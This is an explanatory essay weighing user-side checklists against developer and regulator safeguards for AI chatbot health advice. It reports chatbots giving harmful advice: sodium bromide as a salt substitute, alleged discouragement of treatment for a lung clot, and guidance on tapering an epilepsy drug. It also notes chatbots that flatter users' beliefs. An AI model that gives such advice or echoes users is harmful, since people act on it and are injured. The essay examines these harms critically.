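# Do checklists for users reduce harm from AI health advice?

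## What the checklists ask and what harm they should prevent

A user-side checklist is a short list of questions or steps that members of the public use to check health information before acting on it. Librarians, universities and medical journals began writing such lists for health websites in the late 1990s. Health services, hospitals and newspapers now write them for chatbots based on large language models, such as ChatGPT. The lists are based on the idea that readers who know what to look for will come to less harm from bad advice. Critics doubt this, and would place the duty to prevent harm on the companies that build chatbots and the governments that regulate them.

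About a third of American adults have used AI for health advice and could need such a checklist. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had used an AI tool for health information or advice in the past year, 29% for physical health and 16% for mental health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) put the share at 34%, based on a Pew Research Center survey in late June. KFF asked about the past year, while Pew asked whether people ever use chatbots for any of eight health reasons, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show growth. A question that KFF has repeated gives a better idea of the trend. Good Morning America reported in June that 29% of Americans use AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024.

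Harm depends more on what people do with the answers than on how many people ask. Much of the use is to explain a lab result or a doctor's diagnosis. But a quarter of US adults told Pew that they use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% said they use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Of the people who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. For mental health, it was 42%. It's hard to tell how many of the rest were harmed, because the poll doesn't separate people who asked about vitamin doses, and probably lost nothing by not seeing a doctor, from people who stayed at home with a blood clot.

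### Lists for websites

The best-known early list has four items. Silberg, Lundberg and Musacchio (1997), in *Assessing, controlling, and assuring the quality of medical information on the Internet*, an editorial in the medical journal JAMA, proposed benchmarks that any site should meet:

- authorship: the names of the authors, with their affiliations and credentials
- attribution: references and sources for the content
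- disclosure: who owns the site, who pays for it, and any conflicts of interest
- currency: the dates on which someone posted and updated the content

Each of these four benchmarks is a quality sign, a visible feature that a checklist treats as evidence of reliability. The editorial's subtitle included the warning "Let the reader and viewer beware". The benchmarks are attractive because a reader can apply them without knowing any medicine. But a page can have an author, references, a funding statement and a recent date and still be wrong.

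DISCERN, which appeared soon afterwards, is longer and narrower. It covers only written information about treatment choices, and its developers meant it for patients as well as for people who produce leaflets and websites. According to the founding paper, *DISCERN* (1999), an expert panel drew up the criteria from a random sample of material on heart attack, endometriosis and chronic fatigue syndrome, chosen because the strength of the evidence on them varied. The University of Oxford's *The DISCERN Questionnaire* has 16 questions. The reader answers 15 on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), then rates the publication overall, also out of 5.

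Questions 1 to 8 cover whether the publication is reliable. They include whether its aims are clear, whether it achieves them, whether it is relevant, and whether the reader can see which sources the writers used and when that evidence dates from. They also cover whether the text is balanced, points to further support and mentions uncertainty. Questions 9 to 15 are about the treatments: how each one works, its benefits, its risks, what would happen without treatment, the effect on quality of life, whether there is more than one option, and whether the text helps the reader share the decision with others. Question 16 is the overall rating.

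The scoring is stricter than the questions suggest. To score a full 5 for sources, a text must have references beside its main claims and some means of looking them up. A full 5 for dates requires the dates of the underlying evidence, not just a copyright line. The University of Oxford's *Instructions* add that users must apply the whole instrument and will find it easiest to read the entire publication first. That is a lot to expect of someone with a new symptom, though reasonable for a librarian choosing leaflets. None of the 16 questions is directly about accuracy. DISCERN measures whether a text is open about its evidence and complete in its coverage, and researchers have had to test whether texts with those qualities are also accurate.

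Public guides are shorter and looser. *Evaluating Internet Health Information*, a MedlinePlus checklist from the US National Library of Medicine, has four headings. Under "provider", readers check who runs the site, why, and whether they can contact them. Under "funding", they check where the money comes from and whether the site labels its advertisements. "Quality" covers where the information comes from, how the site selects it, whether experts review it, whether it is up to date and whether it avoids unbelievable or emotional claims. "Privacy" covers what personal information the site asks for and how it will use it. MedlinePlus' *Evaluating Internet Health Information Tutorial* works through two invented heart-health sites that both look professional, and ends by saying that the questions offer no guarantee. It therefore also advises readers to see whether several good sites agree and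 to talk to a health care provider before following anything they find online.

Gagliardi and Jadad counted 47 of these instruments in 1997 and another 51 four years later. None of the new ones had been validated. *The quality of health information on the internet*, a 2002 BMJ editorial, attributed the growing number of instruments to anxiety about harm to patients and suggested that researchers stop producing more.

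### Advice for chatbots

Most of the old signs of quality don't apply to a chatbot's answer. It has no author with credentials and no date of last update, and its references vary from one reply to the next, so the advice to users has changed.

*Using AI to better understand health information*, last reviewed in August 2026 by the Australian government-funded health service Healthdirect, opens with five prompts for people to copy. They can ask for possible causes of their symptoms, ask for a plain-language explanation of a term or test result, add their age and gender to a question, ask about the benefits and risks of common treatments, and ask what to raise with their doctor. Healthdirect then says that AI can't diagnose, can't tell how serious symptoms are, doesn't have the user's history, and can be mistaken or out of date. It warns people against sharing their address, Medicare number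 or full medical history, and against relying on AI for emergencies, diagnosis or treatment decisions, or in place of a professional's advice. It also gives the number of a free 24-hour nurse line.

Healthdirect does not explain how to tell a good answer from a bad one, or suggest checking a second source. There is also some tension in its list, because users may ask about possible causes but must not rely on the reply for a diagnosis, and may ask about treatments but must not decide on one. The distinction between learning and deciding is sensible, but Healthdirect leaves users to keep to it on their own at home.

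*How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026), a Newsweek guide, makes similar points in three dos and three don'ts. It advises readers to use AI to explain jargon, to use it to prepare questions for their doctor, and to ask it for its sources. It advises them not to treat AI's suggestions as an official diagnosis, upload photos or sensitive test results, or use AI to change a medication or dose.

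Apart from tips on privacy and how to write prompts, guides like these give four kinds of instructions: judge the answer itself, compare it with another source, avoid certain questions, and see a clinician.

The checklist items on judging an AI's answer come directly from checklists for judging websites. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Guidance and best practices for using AI* (2026), written for agencies and clinicians who advise the public, recommends that users always ask for credible sources and check the output for broken links, outdated facts and made-up information. In *What's the best way to use ChatGPT for health questions?*, the Sydney Health Literacy Lab at the University of Sydney warns that ChatGPT sometimes makes up references or gives real ones that do not answer the question, and that a confident tone is no reason to trust it. By the Lab's account, users who ask for a source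 still have to open the link and read it.

Some checklists ask users to compare a chatbot's answer with other sources. Mayo Clinic's *Can you trust AI for health advice?* tells readers to "cross-check everything" against the websites of trusted medical organisations. *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot*, an Associated Press guide (Perrone, 2026), describes a quicker check. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, sometimes puts the same information into ChatGPT and Gemini and feels "a little bit more secure" when they agree. Their agreement is probably weaker evidence than agreement with a health service's page, because two chatbots trained on much the same text may share a mistake.

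Other instructions cover what to ask a chatbot in the first place. Harvard Health's *AI in healthcare* presents a traffic-light scheme by Adam Rodman, a physician who studies AI. Definitions, menu plans, explanations of lab reports and preparation for appointments get a green light. New symptoms get yellow, and questions about whether to take a drug or accept a treatment plan get red. The guides differ on test results. Rodman is comfortable with a chatbot explaining a lab report, but the Sydney Health Literacy Lab advises against asking one to interpret a relative's blood tests, because doctors read such results alongside other information. For symptoms, Perrone passes on the advice to skip the chatbot for chest pain, shortness of breath or a severe headache, while Rodman gives a new headache as an example of a yellow-light question. To follow both, a person has to decide how bad the headache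 is, which may be what they wanted to ask the chatbot.

Nearly every guide ends by telling readers to consult a clinician, but some can't easily do so. Among people who had used AI for health, 19% told KFF that a major reason was being unable to afford a provider, and 18% that it was having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% gave the latter reason. Advice to ask a doctor is of little use to these people unless the guide also gives them someone to ask, as Healthdirect does with its nurse line.

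These instructions require different things of the user. Judging an answer takes the skill to spot an error, and comparing it takes time and a sound second source. To avoid a risky question, a person only has to recognise its type before typing it, and seeing a clinician leaves the error-spotting to someone trained for it. Evidence that one kind of instruction works therefore doesn't show that another does. If a lesson teaches people not to ask ChatGPT about treatment, we still don't know whether they can recognise a wrong answer when they get one. The older JAMA benchmarks and DISCERN consist almost entirely of instructions for judging information, while the newer lists rely heavily on avoiding risky questions and seeing clinicians.

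### What counts as harm

Harm means a worse health outcome, or an action that is wrong or comes too late. A false belief alone is not harm. A man who wrongly thinks that antibiotics cure colds, but never asks for any, is unharmed. Beliefs are much easier to study than outcomes, but a lesson that corrects beliefs reduces harm only if people then act differently.

*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet after reading about the dangers of table salt. Following its advice, he replaced sodium chloride with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning.

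In his case, the harm came from a wrong action. The other common form is delay, which usually depends on what researchers call the disposition, the choice of what to do next about symptoms, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Under-triage is advice or a decision that treats a condition as less urgent than it is. Tanatarova describes two lawsuits against OpenAI from 2026, one for each form of harm. Both are so far only allegations. A Florida man says ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment for what proved to be a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. The family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy says she died after tapering off her medication on ChatGPT's advice.

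Chatbots can also do harm by recommending more care than people need. A dentist told Newsweek that some patients now arrive already worried about extensive dental work because of what a chatbot said about a photo of their teeth. This worry is a borderline case, but it becomes harm if the patient pays for unnecessary treatment or avoids the dentist out of fear, or if the distress is severe enough to count as ill health.

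Almost none of this harm gets counted. The bromide patient's doctors learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment and never saw the conversation. DeVerna and colleagues argue that this is typical because a chat leaves no record outside the company's servers, whereas a drug injury produces an adverse-event report and a clinic visit produces a chart entry. They add that a person whom a chatbot wrongly reassured may never connect a late diagnosis with the chat. Without a count of harms, researchers who want to know whether a checklist works mostly have to study the steps that lead up to harm.

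### From a check to a prevented harm

For a checklist to prevent harm, four things have to be true together:

1. The advice is wrong, in a way that would lead to a worse action.
2. The user runs the check, and does so before acting.
3. The check catches the error.
4. The user then acts better than they otherwise would have.

Suppose the man in the bromide case had had all of these checklists. He would first have had to recognize that a question about salt needed checking. Rodman's traffic lights might well not have prompted him to check, since advice about diet is on the green list. Asking for sources could have turned up genuine chemistry sources that had nothing to do with eating sodium bromide. Searching for the safety of sodium bromide or calling a doctor would probably have exposed the problem. Even then, he would have had to go back to ordinary salt, or less of it, instead of trying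 another substitute.

A failure at any one step is enough to undo the rest. Even a very good test for errors does not help people who never use it, and a user who correctly doubts an answer but has no better option may do what they would have done anyway. The kinds of instruction also apply at different steps. Judging and comparing are meant to catch the error. Avoiding a question means the user gets no answer, right or wrong. Seeing a clinician can work even when the user has noticed nothing wrong, as long as the visit comes before the user acts on the answer.

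When the advice is right, there is no harm to prevent, so a check can only waste time or cause a false alarm, in which someone doubts or rejects correct advice. If a chatbot rightly tells a man with chest pain to call an ambulance, and a checklist leads him to dismiss the answer because it came without references, the checklist has caused harm.

A score for errors caught means little without a score for false alarms, because a person who distrusts everything catches every error. A good check should improve discernment, the ability to tell accurate from inaccurate information, rather than make people trust or doubt all of it more.

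A shortened form of DISCERN gives an idea of how far apart the two scores can lie. In *Brief DISCERN, six questions for the evaluation of evidence-based content*, its developers reported that a cut-off of 16 points had a specificity of 0.945 and a sensitivity of 0.357 for finding websites with good content. Put in terms of errors, the cut-off screened out about 19 of every 20 poor sites, which sounds excellent. It also screened out about 64 of every 100 good ones. If 80 sites in 100 were good, a reader who followed it would turn away 19 poor sites and 51 good ones. (The predictive values in the same abstract do not fit these two rates, so the numbers are better as an illustration than as a measurement.)

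The mix of good and bad advice matters as much as the check. If 95 of the 100 sites had been good, the same reader would have rejected about 5 poor ones and 61 good ones. Likewise, as chatbots' answers improve, a check with fixed error rates will catch fewer bad answers and reject more good ones. The harm from rejecting a good answer depends on what the person does instead. Someone who rings a nurse has lost little, but Wachter told Perrone that the alternative to a chatbot is often "nothing, or the patient winging it".

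## The case for teaching users to check

Millions of people already ask chatbots about their health and will probably keep doing so whatever anyone advises. Supporters of teaching users to check therefore argue that patients who are "winging it" should get help to do it well. A team led from Birmingham, England, is now writing guidance on that basis.

### The Health Chatbot Users' Guide

Khair, Kale and colleagues (2026) announced the guide in *Building The Health Chatbot Users' Guide*, published in Nature Health on 19 February. It will cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and Gemini. Its 19 authors include Joseph Alderman, an anaesthetist and clinical lecturer at the University of Birmingham; Charlotte Blease, who studies health AI at Uppsala University and Harvard Medical School; and Andrea Downing of the patient advocacy group The Light Collective. The University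 of Birmingham and its partner hospital trust lead the work, with experts from more than 20 institutions, according to the university's *World-first safety guide for public use of AI health chatbots*.

Three members of the public are co-investigators, and they set the programme's direction with a public steering group. The aim is advice that people of any age or reading level can use. Alderman told Nutrition Insight (*World's first AI chatbot safety guide underway*) that the team will also ask people which techniques get them the best responses, so that others can try them. Users can say which techniques are convenient and clear, but they are less reliable on accuracy, because someone who liked a chatbot's answer may never learn whether it was right.

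The team argues from harm reduction, a public health term for making a risky activity safer instead of trying to stop it. Needle exchanges for people who inject drugs are the standard example. In Alderman's words, ignoring the shift to chatbots "leaves the public to navigate a hazardous information landscape unaided". The team describes a "governance vacuum", in which each user has to separate sound advice from invented advice. It worries about plausible but wrong answers, chatbots that agree with whatever the user already believes, biases that widen health inequalities, and the loss of private data.

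Guidance suits some of these dangers better than others. Anyone can decide not to type in their name and date of birth. But a user can't easily tell that a chatbot gives worse answers to people like them, because they see only the answers it gives them.

Harm reduction also assumes that the activity has benefits worth keeping. Adam Rodman, the physician behind the traffic-light scheme, told TIME that language models are "the best tool to help you understand your health right now", but that people should not rely on them as a doctor. If he is right, advice that frightened people away from chatbots would deprive them of that help.

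In March, DHInsights' *Guidance for patient use of AI is in the works* (2026) described some of the team's likely advice. Its three early "red lines" were entering information that identifies you, using a chatbot in a medical emergency, and using one to calculate a dose of medication. The recommended uses were getting plain-language information, refining questions for an appointment and checking facts. The last of these is awkward, since Alderman also told Nutrition Insight that users should look at the references behind a chatbot's answer and verify what matters with sources such as the NHS or the World Health Organization. He reasons that some invented answers are obvious and others are subtle, which is a good argument for comparing sources rather than judging an answer by how plausible it sounds.

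The project's short title is "Ask smart, stay safe". The Health Foundation's *From chatbots to clinics* (2026), a November interview with Alderman, has a subtitle about staying "SMART" about AI. The project's content so far is similar to the guides that health services already publish, and differs mainly in how the team is producing it.

It's much less clear how anyone will know whether the guide works. DHInsights reported that the team planned to agree on the best and worst uses of chatbots, survey experts, approve the final advice and release it later in 2026. The project entry for *The Health Chatbot Users' Guide* at the University of Birmingham lists dates of 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2027 and funding from the hospital trust. None of these descriptions includes a trial, or any other study of whether the guide changes what readers do. A survey can show that experts agree with the advice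 but, as with DISCERN, not that it works. A simple test would be to give the guide to a random half of a group of volunteers, show everyone the same mix of right and wrong chatbot answers, and record what each person would do next.

### Flashman's case to the NHS

In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (Patient Safety Learning, 2026), Clive Flashman, the charity's chief digital officer, considers who should do the teaching. He reports that participants in workshops the charity ran in October repeatedly said that patients now use AI where they once used Google. They ask it about symptoms and use it to prepare for appointments, write complaints about their care and look for faults in clinicians' treatment plans.

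Flashman contrasts this with Care.data, an NHS England programme to join up patient records. Up to 1.5 million people had registered to opt out by May 2016, and NHS England closed the programme that July. He argues that many of the same patients now paste diagnoses, test results and medication lists into commercial products that fall outside the NHS's legal safeguards. He is guessing that they are the same patients, but health data does now go to commercial products that it didn't go to before.

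He concedes that teaching people to use commercial AI is not the NHS's role and that it has "no obvious mandate" to do so. But he argues, on harm-reduction grounds, that patients will use the tools anyway, so the NHS should consider helping them do so more safely and effectively. He draws on a February 2026 study led by the Oxford Internet Institute, in which 1,298 UK adults worked through medical scenarios, and says the weakest link is the conversation between patient and model.

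Teaching patients to give fuller information and read the reply more carefully could improve a weak conversation, but developers could also improve it by building a chatbot that asks better questions and puts the urgent point first. The NHS can start teaching patients without any company's permission, which is a practical reason to favour that approach but not evidence that it would work better.

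According to BMJ Future Health (2026), Flashman has also cited a Canadian Medical Association survey as showing that harm was five times as common among patients who acted on a chatbot's health advice as among other patients. The comparison can't separate the effect of the advice from differences between the two groups. People who follow a chatbot's advice may be sicker, or may have no doctor to ask. Even if the advice did cause the harm, the figure would be at least as good a reason to tell people not to follow it as to teach them to check it.

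### Skills and autonomy

Some psychologists defend teaching on more general grounds. They criticise nudging, which Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig (2020), in *Citizens Versus the Internet*, describe as changing people's behaviour through their environment without changing their minds. A chatbot that puts an emergency number at the top of every answer about chest pain nudges its users. The alternative is boosting, or improving people's own ability to make decisions.

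Ralph Hertwig, of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, says patients should always ask for statistics in absolute numbers. For example, Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, reduces the chance of a stroke from 28 in 1,000 to 15 in 1,000. An advertiser could truthfully call this a 46% reduction, but in absolute terms it is 13 fewer strokes per 1,000 people. Patients can apply the rule to a leaflet, a newspaper story or a chatbot's answer, and they can ask the chatbot for absolute numbers in a follow-up question. Supporters of boosting expect people to carry skills like this into new settings.

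Knowing how to read evidence isn't enough to tell whether a chatbot invented it. In the example, asking for absolute numbers makes a true figure easier to understand, but if the chatbot made up the 28 and the 15, the patient only gets a clearer statement of a false claim.

The argument from autonomy has two parts. Herzog and Hertwig, in *Boosting*, a 2025 review, repeat the criticism that nudging depends on well-meaning designers, and add that people's decision-making is less flawed than nudging's supporters assume. A chatbot's designer is a company with commercial reasons to keep people using it. Hertwig regards skills as a counterweight to such "commercial nudging". The health ethics paper *Are Health Nudges (Dis)Empowering?* agrees that boosts are "clearly empowering", but notes that some alternatives to nudging still come from professionals or politicians without the public taking part.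 The Birmingham team's public steering group is a reasonable answer to that complaint.

No trial could refute the claim that people should be able to make informed decisions about their own health. But that claim supports a particular checklist only if the checklist teaches people a real skill. Someone who wrongly believes she has learned to spot bad advice is no better informed, and may act on bad advice with more confidence.

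### The premises

Put together, the practical case rests on five premises:

1. People already use chatbots for health and will continue to.
2. Rules for these products lag behind their use.
3. Some users have no quick access to a clinician.
4. Guidance is cheap.
5. Skills outlast any one product.

All five are empirical, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

The first premise is the safest. According to DHInsights, OpenAI has said that 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, and Microsoft has said that Copilot receives 50 million health questions a day. *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), a King's College London survey of 2,093 UK adults in March, found that 15% said they had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service. The premise would fail if use fell sharply, but that looks unlikely. A more serious threat to the argument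 is that guidance might increase use. If an NHS guide made chatbots seem officially approved, and people then asked them questions they would otherwise have asked a nurse, the guide could add to the harm. A trial could detect this by counting how often people in each group used a chatbot, and for what.

The second premise is true in the UK for now. King's College London notes that AI in healthcare has no single regulatory framework and that a national commission is still considering what the rules should be. Medical Brief reported that Graham Lord, who led the research, called the result "an unregulated AI healthcare system alongside the NHS". The premise would no longer hold if binding rules prevented the worst errors or if developers fixed their products voluntarily. Users may already have some protection, since 76% of people who had used AI for health advice said that a chatbot had at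 some point encouraged them to see a professional.

For the third premise, Policy Connect's *AI-assisted triage tools* puts the average wait for a non-urgent GP appointment in 2026 at one to three weeks. A quarter of the health users in the King's survey gave NHS waits as one of their top three reasons for using a chatbot. Since health users made up about 41% of the sample, that is roughly one UK adult in ten. Convenience (46%) and curiosity (45%) were more common reasons, so most users probably have other options. The premise would not support guidance if the people who can't reach a clinician were the least likely to see the guide or be able to follow it.

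Another 39% of health users weren't sure whether their problem was serious enough for a GP. They want help deciding whether to go, and "see a clinician if worried" offers little. In the same survey, 21% had decided against seeking professional advice because of something a chatbot said. King's College London points out that some of them will have had conditions too minor to need care. Good guidance would have to send the rest to a doctor without telling everyone to go.

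The cost of guidance depends on the kind. Hertwig maintains that people can gain skills "without prohibitive costs", and a web page costs almost nothing per reader. Lessons cost more, from the short ones on ChatGPT in the Sydney Health Literacy Lab's trial to the school courses in the Informed Health Choices trials. Checking also takes users time and can lead them to doubt sound advice. The premise that guidance is cheap would fail if only the expensive kinds worked. Supporters should therefore take their cost and their results from the same kind of guidance.

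The fifth premise is the most doubtful. Products change fast. Microsoft and Amazon both announced health agents within a month of the Birmingham announcement. The history of checklists is also discouraging, since the JAMA benchmarks became much less useful when people moved from websites to chatbots, although Hertwig's rule about absolute numbers would have survived the change. Skills based on evidence or medicine probably last longer than those based on the look of a page or the weaknesses of a particular model. Even the red line on doses could become outdated if chatbots became reliable at the arithmetic. Researchers could test the premise by teaching people on one chatbot and testing them months later on another that makes different errors. The premise would fail if the benefit had disappeared by then.

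Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion requires a sixth, that people who receive the guidance will use it and make better decisions. Otherwise, a cheap, timely and popular guide might not prevent any harm.

### Guidance for the meantime

A more modest version of the case is only that guidance helps while better protections are built, which is probably closer to what most supporters believe. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Boosting decision-making skills* calls for a policy mix that includes regulation and incentives as well as boosting. The American Medical Association works on both guidance and protections. In its *5 prompts to help patients get the most out of AI chatbots*, its chief executive, John Whyte, recommends prompts that help patients ask better questions and understand their options. Its AI centre works with regulators and technology companies on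 benchmarks for safe use, according to the association's *AI chatbots for health*.

This modest version of the case is much harder to refute. Skills no longer have to outlast the product, and guidance only has to work better than leaving people alone until regulation arrives, not better than regulation itself. The argument still needs the sixth premise, and it also requires that guidance not delay the protections it stands in for, as it would if ministers or companies used a guide as a reason to wait. In the King's survey, 76% of the public wanted official approval for AI tools used in patient care, even if that slowed adoption. Researchers could test whether guidance weakens such support by asking the same question about consumer chatbots after showing half the respondents a user guide.

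The Birmingham project ends 13 months after its announcement, which is a long time for a stopgap when the products change every few weeks. A health service can put a nurse line's number on its website today.

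## The case for placing the duty on developers and regulators

OpenAI can change what ChatGPT tells someone who asks how to come off an epilepsy drug, and a regulator could require it to, but a health service can't change the answer. People who would place the duty on developers and regulators start from this difference in control. They favour upstream safeguards, which a developer, a regulator or a health service applies before the advice reaches the user. These safeguards cover everyone who asks the question, including people who have never seen a checklist. The best arguments for them come from safety engineering, behavioural science and privacy law.

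### Removing a hazard before warning about it

Safety engineers use a hierarchy of controls, which ranks protections by how little they depend on people behaving well. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health uses a five-level version for workplaces. An employer should start at the top and move down only for the risk that remains. The chatbot examples below are an analogy, not part of the institute's scheme.

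| Level | A workshop with a toxic solvent | A chatbot that answers health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Redesign the job so that it needs no solvent | Refuse to write a schedule for stopping a prescription drug |
| Substitution | Use a less toxic solvent | Send the question to a nurse line or a purpose-built medical model |
| Engineering controls | Install an extractor hood | Detect emergency symptoms and put the emergency number first |
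| Administrative controls | Train staff and put up warning signs | Publish guides and label answers as fallible |
| Protective equipment | Hand out respirators | Have users check each answer themselves |

Warnings rank low because they work only if a person notices the warning, understands it, remembers it at the right moment and obeys it. If four in five people managed each step, only about 41 in 100 would manage all four. An extractor hood can fail too, but a technician can test it once and repair it for everyone in the room.

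The "Keep out of reach of children" label on a medicine bottle depends on parents being careful every day, while a child-resistant cap still works when they forget. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated in 1996 that child-resistant packaging had cut young children's death rate from swallowing prescription drugs by about 45%. The label stayed on the bottle, which is consistent with the hierarchy because it ranks labels below caps without ruling them out.

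The analogy is imperfect because solvent fumes help nobody, while an answer that harms one user may help another. Eliminating the answer also removes that benefit. The hierarchy ranks controls by how reliably they reduce a hazard, with little regard for the benefits lost. It therefore supports strict safeguards mainly where a wrong answer is very dangerous and a right one is easy to get elsewhere. Changing the dose of an epilepsy drug fits that description much better than explaining a cholesterol result.

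BMJ's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian or therapist* (2025), an opinion piece, applies similar reasoning to chatbot design. It describes ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as "everything chatbots", "built to please rather than to pause", and contrasts them with narrower medical models, whose developers can limit their scope and filter out harmful content. This amounts to substitution, but the piece's example, Google's MedLM, which Google has since retired, summarised notes for clinicians, so patients could never have used it instead.

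### Attention to individuals and attention to the system

Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, two behavioural scientists, published a criticism of much of their own field in 2022, *The i-Frame and the s-Frame*. The i-frame treats a social problem as the result of individuals' choices. The s-frame treats it as the result of the rules, prices and incentives under which people choose. Nudges and lessons both belong to the i-frame, so the criticism applies to both sides of the debate between nudging and boosting. It has four steps:

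1. Measures aimed at individuals leave the system as it is, and their effects are usually small.
2. Having such a measure on offer makes a problem look solvable without costly new rules, so voters and politicians press less hard for the rules.
3. Companies that profit from the existing system have a reason to promote measures aimed at individuals.
4. A programme can therefore help everyone who takes part a little and still leave the public worse off.

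BP's promotion of a personal carbon footprint calculator is a well-known example of the third step. Evidence for the second step comes from earlier experiments on climate policy by Loewenstein, David Hagmann and Emily Ho. In 2019 they reported that people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a nudge that enrolled households in green energy by default. The drop disappeared when the researchers played down the cost of the tax and disclosed how little the nudge would achieve. If this carries over to health advice, a user guide that states how little it can do should distract people less than one that says it will keep them safe.

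The argument only partly fits health chatbots. Health services, charities and newspapers write most of the guides, and they don't profit from leaving chatbots unregulated. But OpenAI has a very short checklist of its own, which lawyers suing the company quote in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026): "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." This costs OpenAI nothing and leaves the checking to the user, as Chater and Loewenstein would expect.

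There is less evidence that user guides weaken the demand for rules. The British Heart Foundation's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI summaries on search engines* urges the public to look beyond AI summaries and visit trusted sources, and the charity has also campaigned for the UK government to set standards. However, campaigners are probably the people least likely to lose interest in regulation because of user guides.

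### The privacy precedent

Governments have tried giving the public a huge checking task in data privacy. Under what the law professor Daniel Solove calls "privacy self-management", a company tells people how it will use their data, they accept or refuse, and the law mostly leaves them to protect their own privacy. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), Solove argued that this approach fails for two sets of reasons.

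Most people don't read privacy notices. Those who do often can't understand them, and those who understand them often don't know enough to judge the risk. Better education might help with all three problems.

The other reasons apply even to careful experts. Too many companies hold data for anyone to manage each one separately. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American would spend about 200 hours a year reading every privacy policy they came across online. Harm also often comes from combining facts that were harmless when the person shared them, and it may appear years later.

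Heavy chatbot users have the same problem of scale. Bowen Wan, the Seattle woman with epilepsy, averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). If one message in ten concerned her health, checking each of those for two minutes would have taken her five hours a week.

Solove's point about combination also applies. Over a month, someone may get fifty mild reassurances that together keep them from seeing a doctor. Each of the fifty could pass a checklist for judging one answer at a time.

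But a chatbot user has two advantages over someone reading privacy notices. They can look up many medical claims, whereas nobody outside a company can look up what it will later do with their data. They also need to check only what they are about to act on. Stopping a drug is one decision, even after a hundred messages. Solove's objection therefore applies more to Mayo Clinic's advice to "cross-check everything" than to a rule to call a pharmacist before changing a dose.

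Solove didn't propose abolishing consent. He worried that rules that make people's choices for them would be paternalistic, which is the dilemma in his title. Restrictions on AI health answers raise the same worry.

### What 115 charities asked for

In the UK, the most prominent call for upstream safeguards is the Patient Information Forum's *Open letter* of 2026, which 115 health charities and membership organisations signed. The Forum represents people who produce health information. It wrote the letter with Marie Curie, Cancer Research UK, Macmillan Cancer Support and the British Heart Foundation, and addressed it to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for artificial intelligence. The signatories want the government to lead a UK-wide framework with:

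- minimum safety standards, which AI companies, the health system, regulators, patient organisations and charities would agree together
- monitoring of how AI-generated health information affects patient safety, public health and health inequalities
- a recognised way to verify trusted UK health sources, building on schemes such as the PIF TICK, the Forum's own quality mark
- AI systems that give priority to verified NHS and accredited UK sources, and cite them
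- guidance on high-risk topics, where systems should direct users to trusted information and support
- mandatory transparency, including warnings that AI wrote the information and that it may be inaccurate
- effective signposting to NHS services, health professionals and specialist organisations

Monitoring may be the most useful item, because almost nobody counts the harm. The demand on high-risk topics resembles Rodman's red light, except that the developer, not the user, would have to recognise the dangerous question.

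The two demands about sources would shift the job of looking for signs of quality from the user to the chatbot. A chatbot that favoured pages with the PIF TICK would apply a checklist on the user's behalf, without getting tired or forgetting. The benefit would still depend on whether the mark goes to accurate pages, and the chatbot could still misreport a good page or apply it to the wrong patient.

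The charities also ask for warnings to users, which come near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls. They evidently regard warnings as one of several layers of protection, alongside upstream measures. How much a warning adds depends on whether it changes what people do, and researchers have tested this in experiments.

In *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*, the signatories report that almost half of the Patient Information Forum's members had seen errors about their own subject in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The Eve Appeal, a charity for gynaecological cancers, posed as patients with typical symptoms and found that ChatGPT missed some of the symptoms and gave outdated information. In *AI models providing health information must operate within a regulatory framework*, the Forum's director, Sophie Randall (2026),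 partly blames competition between companies, whose tools she describes as "learning on the job".

The charities have an interest in the changes proposed in the letter, which would send readers back to their websites. More than six in ten have lost web traffic since the summaries appeared. The Forum could also gain from official recognition of its mark. The errors are still real, but these interests are a good reason for someone other than the Forum to decide which sources count as verified.

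### How the law divides the duty now

Medical device law, the obvious source of a duty on developers, mostly does not cover general-purpose chatbots. In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intent largely from the maker's claims. A company that sells a general assistant and makes no medical claims is therefore generally not subject to the FDA's device rules, even if many people ask the assistant about chest pain. Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, but not software that advises patients, so a developer that claimed its chatbot could diagnose patients would have trouble avoiding the rules.

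The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) took a similar position in 2023, when it said that a general-purpose language model with no medical claims was unlikely to be a medical device, but that one a developer had adapted or directed to a medical purpose was likely to be one. The national commission on AI in healthcare could recommend changes. A statement in Digital Health's *One in four UK patients using AI and social media* promised that the commission's work would match innovation with "the right safeguards", and repeated the usual advice that chatbots should not replace a health professional.

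Under these rules, a disclaimer such as "Not a substitute for medical advice" is a warning to users that also supports the developer's legal position that the product has no medical purpose. The MHRA doesn't accept such a disclaimer, however, if the developer makes medical claims elsewhere. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 "to support, not replace, medical care", but the name makes it harder to argue that the product has no medical purpose.

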